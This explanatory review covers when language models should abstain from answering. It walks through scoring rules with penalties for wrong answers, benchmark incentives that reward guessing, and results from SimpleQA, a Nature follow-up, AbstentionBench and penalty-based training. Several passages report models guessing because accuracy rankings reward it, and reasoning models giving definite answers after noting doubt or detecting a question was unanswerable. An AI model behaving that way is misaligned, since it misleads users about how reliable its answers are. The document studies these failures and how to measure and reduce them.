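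Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognise the absurdity of asserting something while denying that you believe it. They gave 200 claims, such as "The side gate is closed", to eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged whether it made sense for a fictional speaker, Robin, to say each claim followed by "but I don't believe that". Overall, they accepted this less often than a harmless ending ("but that's okay") and more often than a contradiction ("but it isn't"), which is also how people rank the three. When Robin was only reading the claim aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of "but I don't believe that" rose by 53 percentage points when the models used reasoning and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless ending rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

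The models were less consistent when the researchers asked about Robin's state of mind. The models rated how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each of 12 situations and, separately, how likely each situation was given that she had said it. With reasoning on, they accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that their own ratings of Robin had ruled out, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Consistent with this, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

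The experiment concerns a fictional speaker, so it doesn't show whether models disclaim their own answers. But a confidence report can contain a similar clash. "The capital is Canberra. Confidence: 20%" asserts an answer and also implies that it's probably wrong. "My best guess is Canberra, but it's probably wrong" avoids the clash, because a guess doesn't imply belief. "B, 30%" is also fine on a multiple-choice test that requires an answer, since readers know B may be a guess.

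### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is more than 0 only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, it should always guess.

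Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it instead abstains on the 30 it is least sure of, and would have got 10 of those right, it gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| Policy | Answer rate | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70 | −20 |
| Abstain on 30 at random | 70% | 49 | 21 | 70% | 49 | −14 |
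| Abstain on the 30 least sure | 70% | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60 | +30 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0 | 0 | none given | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining on the answers the model is least sure of raises accuracy from 70% to 86% and the score from −20 to +30, but also withholds 10 right answers. Abstaining at random leaves accuracy unchanged, so the gain in accuracy depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The withheld answers had a one in three chance of being right, so withholding them raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.5.

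### A small change in confidence

At the 75% threshold, a model whose stated confidence falls from 0.78 to 0.73 abstains instead of answering. Meyer and colleagues measured average changes of about this size when they reworded the request.

The effect on the score is much smaller. With a penalty of 3, an answer with probability p of being right earns 4p − 3 points on average, so withholding one that is 78% likely to be right loses only 0.12 points. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If a new wording lowers every stated confidence by 5 percentage points, the model stops answering 10 of 100 questions, but its expected total score falls by only 1 point. A developer who looked only at the score could easily miss this change, even though users would notice the missing answers.

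An interval can fail to settle whether to answer, even if the model reports the same one every time. If a model reports 60% to 95%, the expected score for answering ranges from −0.6 to +0.8. A user who goes by the lower end should abstain, but one who goes by the midpoint, 77.5%, should answer.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because benchmarks reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a reply that contains factual errors.

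They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the rule above, rearranged to give the penalty for a chosen threshold. (The paper pairs a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model could then adjust to the stakes, and an evaluator could check whether it answers only when it is sure enough.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Of all the questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks first if a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses more than about 0.04 points.

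*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up study in *Nature*, compares GPT-5-mini's answers with and without an instruction to always guess. Without special instructions, the model answered 36.8% of the questions, getting 16.0% of all questions right and 20.8% wrong. When told to always guess, it answered 98.5%, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Guessing therefore added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed the same, the model had been right to abstain on about nine in ten of the additional questions it answered.

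The same study tested four larger models in February 2026, with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The answer rates and accuracies in the table are calculated from the study's rounded scores, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Answer rate | Accuracy of answers | Answer rate with check | Accuracy of answers with check | Right answers lost per 100 questions |
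|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% | 3 |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right one. A company that cares about mistakes would probably accept that trade, but every model scores lower with the check on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

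Telling the models how the test would be scored helped somewhat. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score without the check was 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four still had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

These results support the claim that accuracy rankings discourage abstaining. They don't show how much of models' current guessing the rankings have caused, because the ways developers train models could also encourage guessing.

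### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has a right answer, though the model may not know it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead contains more than 35,000 questions, from 20 datasets, that nobody could answer as asked. Some lack information, as when a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without stating its weight. Others have an unclear purpose, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

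The main measure is how often a model abstains when it should. This ranged from nearly always on one set of unknowable questions to almost never on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. A model could get a perfect result by abstaining on everything, but the models tested seldom abstained on answerable questions.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than versions without that training, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect that a problem can't be solved but don't report it. In a separate comparison of training stages, Kirichenko and colleagues found that rewarding a model for verifiably correct answers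 reduced its abstentions, as expected if the reward counts an abstention as a failure.

The study's models, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the program that classified replies matched human labels on only 88% of a sample. The program also counted answers with caveats as abstentions, which is much broader than counting only empty replies but suits these questions. A reply such as "I need the dog's weight" is more useful than silence or a probability interval, because the user then knows how to get an answer.

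### Training models to abstain

A developer can put the penalty for mistakes into the training reward. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B. For a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. These are the points from the rule above multiplied by 1 − t, so the best policy is still to answer only when p is above t.

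In an early experiment, a version trained this way averaged 0.034 on TriviaQA. A version trained with one point for a right answer and zero for a mistake or an abstention scored about −0.133. The training reward can therefore affect how well a model chooses when to answer, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies.

The main experiment compared this training with a separate selector, which is added to the network and trained to decide whether to show the original model's answer. The researchers also tried using P(True) to make that decision, before and after rescaling it to match accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions. The table averages results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. None of the methods used NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, for training or rescaling.

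| Method | TriviaQA: answer rate | Accuracy of answers | Score | NQ-Open: answer rate | Accuracy of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 57.1% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 25.9% | −0.279 |
| Training with the penalty (best version) | 27.6% | 77.9% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 51.5% | −0.023 |
| P(True), not rescaled | 71.0% | 64.3% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 29.6% | −0.229 |
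| P(True), rescaled | 20.2% | 77.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 36.4% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 57.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the rescaled P(True) and made fewer mistakes in its answers. It scored 0.018 higher (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). At a threshold of 0.85, the rescaled P(True) accepted only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector accepted 20.9%, of which 88.7% were right.

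On NQ-Open, no method did better than always abstaining. The selector ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. At the 0.65 threshold, only about 54% of the answers it let through were right. The automatic grading was also too strict. A person reviewed 150 replies and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades brought the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.004, which is too close to zero to say whether it beats always abstaining.

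Changing the details of the penalty training had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that the training scored each reply by how much its reward exceeded the average reward of other replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, each loses the same penalty t, so t cancels out of the comparison. The model can therefore learn from the size of the penalty only when some of its sampled replies are abstentions. Consistent with this weak signal, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the answer rate on TriviaQA by only about two percentage points in the two versions for which Terven and colleagues report the change.

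### Abstaining compared with intervals

An abstention usually gives the reader less information than an answer with an interval. With a penalty of 3, a reader who gets no answer can't tell whether the model was 74% confident in Canberra or had no idea, or learn its best answer. "Canberra, 60% to 95%" gives both the answer and the model's confidence, so readers with different stakes can make different decisions.

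Abstentions are easier to score than intervals, however, because the penalty rule rewards honest abstaining, while no ordinary numerical score reliably rewards honest intervals. The rule is also hard to game, since a model that answered only the question it was surest of could get 100% accuracy but would earn just one point.

Asking the same question with several penalties recovers some of the lost information. If a model answers when the penalty is 1 but abstains when it is 3, its probability is between 50% and 75%. That range comes from the evaluator's choice of penalties, and the model may have an exact probability within it. A model that is exactly 60% sure would make the same two choices as a model whose actual interval is 60% to 95% and that decides by the lower end.

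With enough thresholds, the choices amount to a single stated confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and someone picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and shows the answer only if c is above t. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring, a shown answer earns z − t, where z is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is

∫₀ᶜ (z − t) dt = cz − c²/2

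This is half of z − (c − z)², the training reward described earlier, under which a model does best by stating its true probability. We can therefore tell from a stated probability whether the model would answer at any given threshold, whereas an abstention tells us this for only one threshold.

Whether an abstention or an interval is better depends on who uses it. An automatic process has to act, so an abstention suits it well, provided the developer has set the threshold for that use. A program needs a further rule before it can act on an interval. A reader who can check answers generally gets more from an interval, because they can look up even a doubtful answer. But this advantage disappears if readers ignore the interval and believe the answer. The *Nature* study makes this point about low confidence in general, and suggests that withholding low-confidence answers may be better for people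 who disregard warnings.

The company with human checkers can use both abstaining and intervals. Its program can withhold from publication any answer whose lower probability is below the threshold, and pass the answer and its interval to the checker. In the example with 100 questions, the checker would receive 30 suggested answers instead of 30 blanks, and 10 of them would only need confirming.
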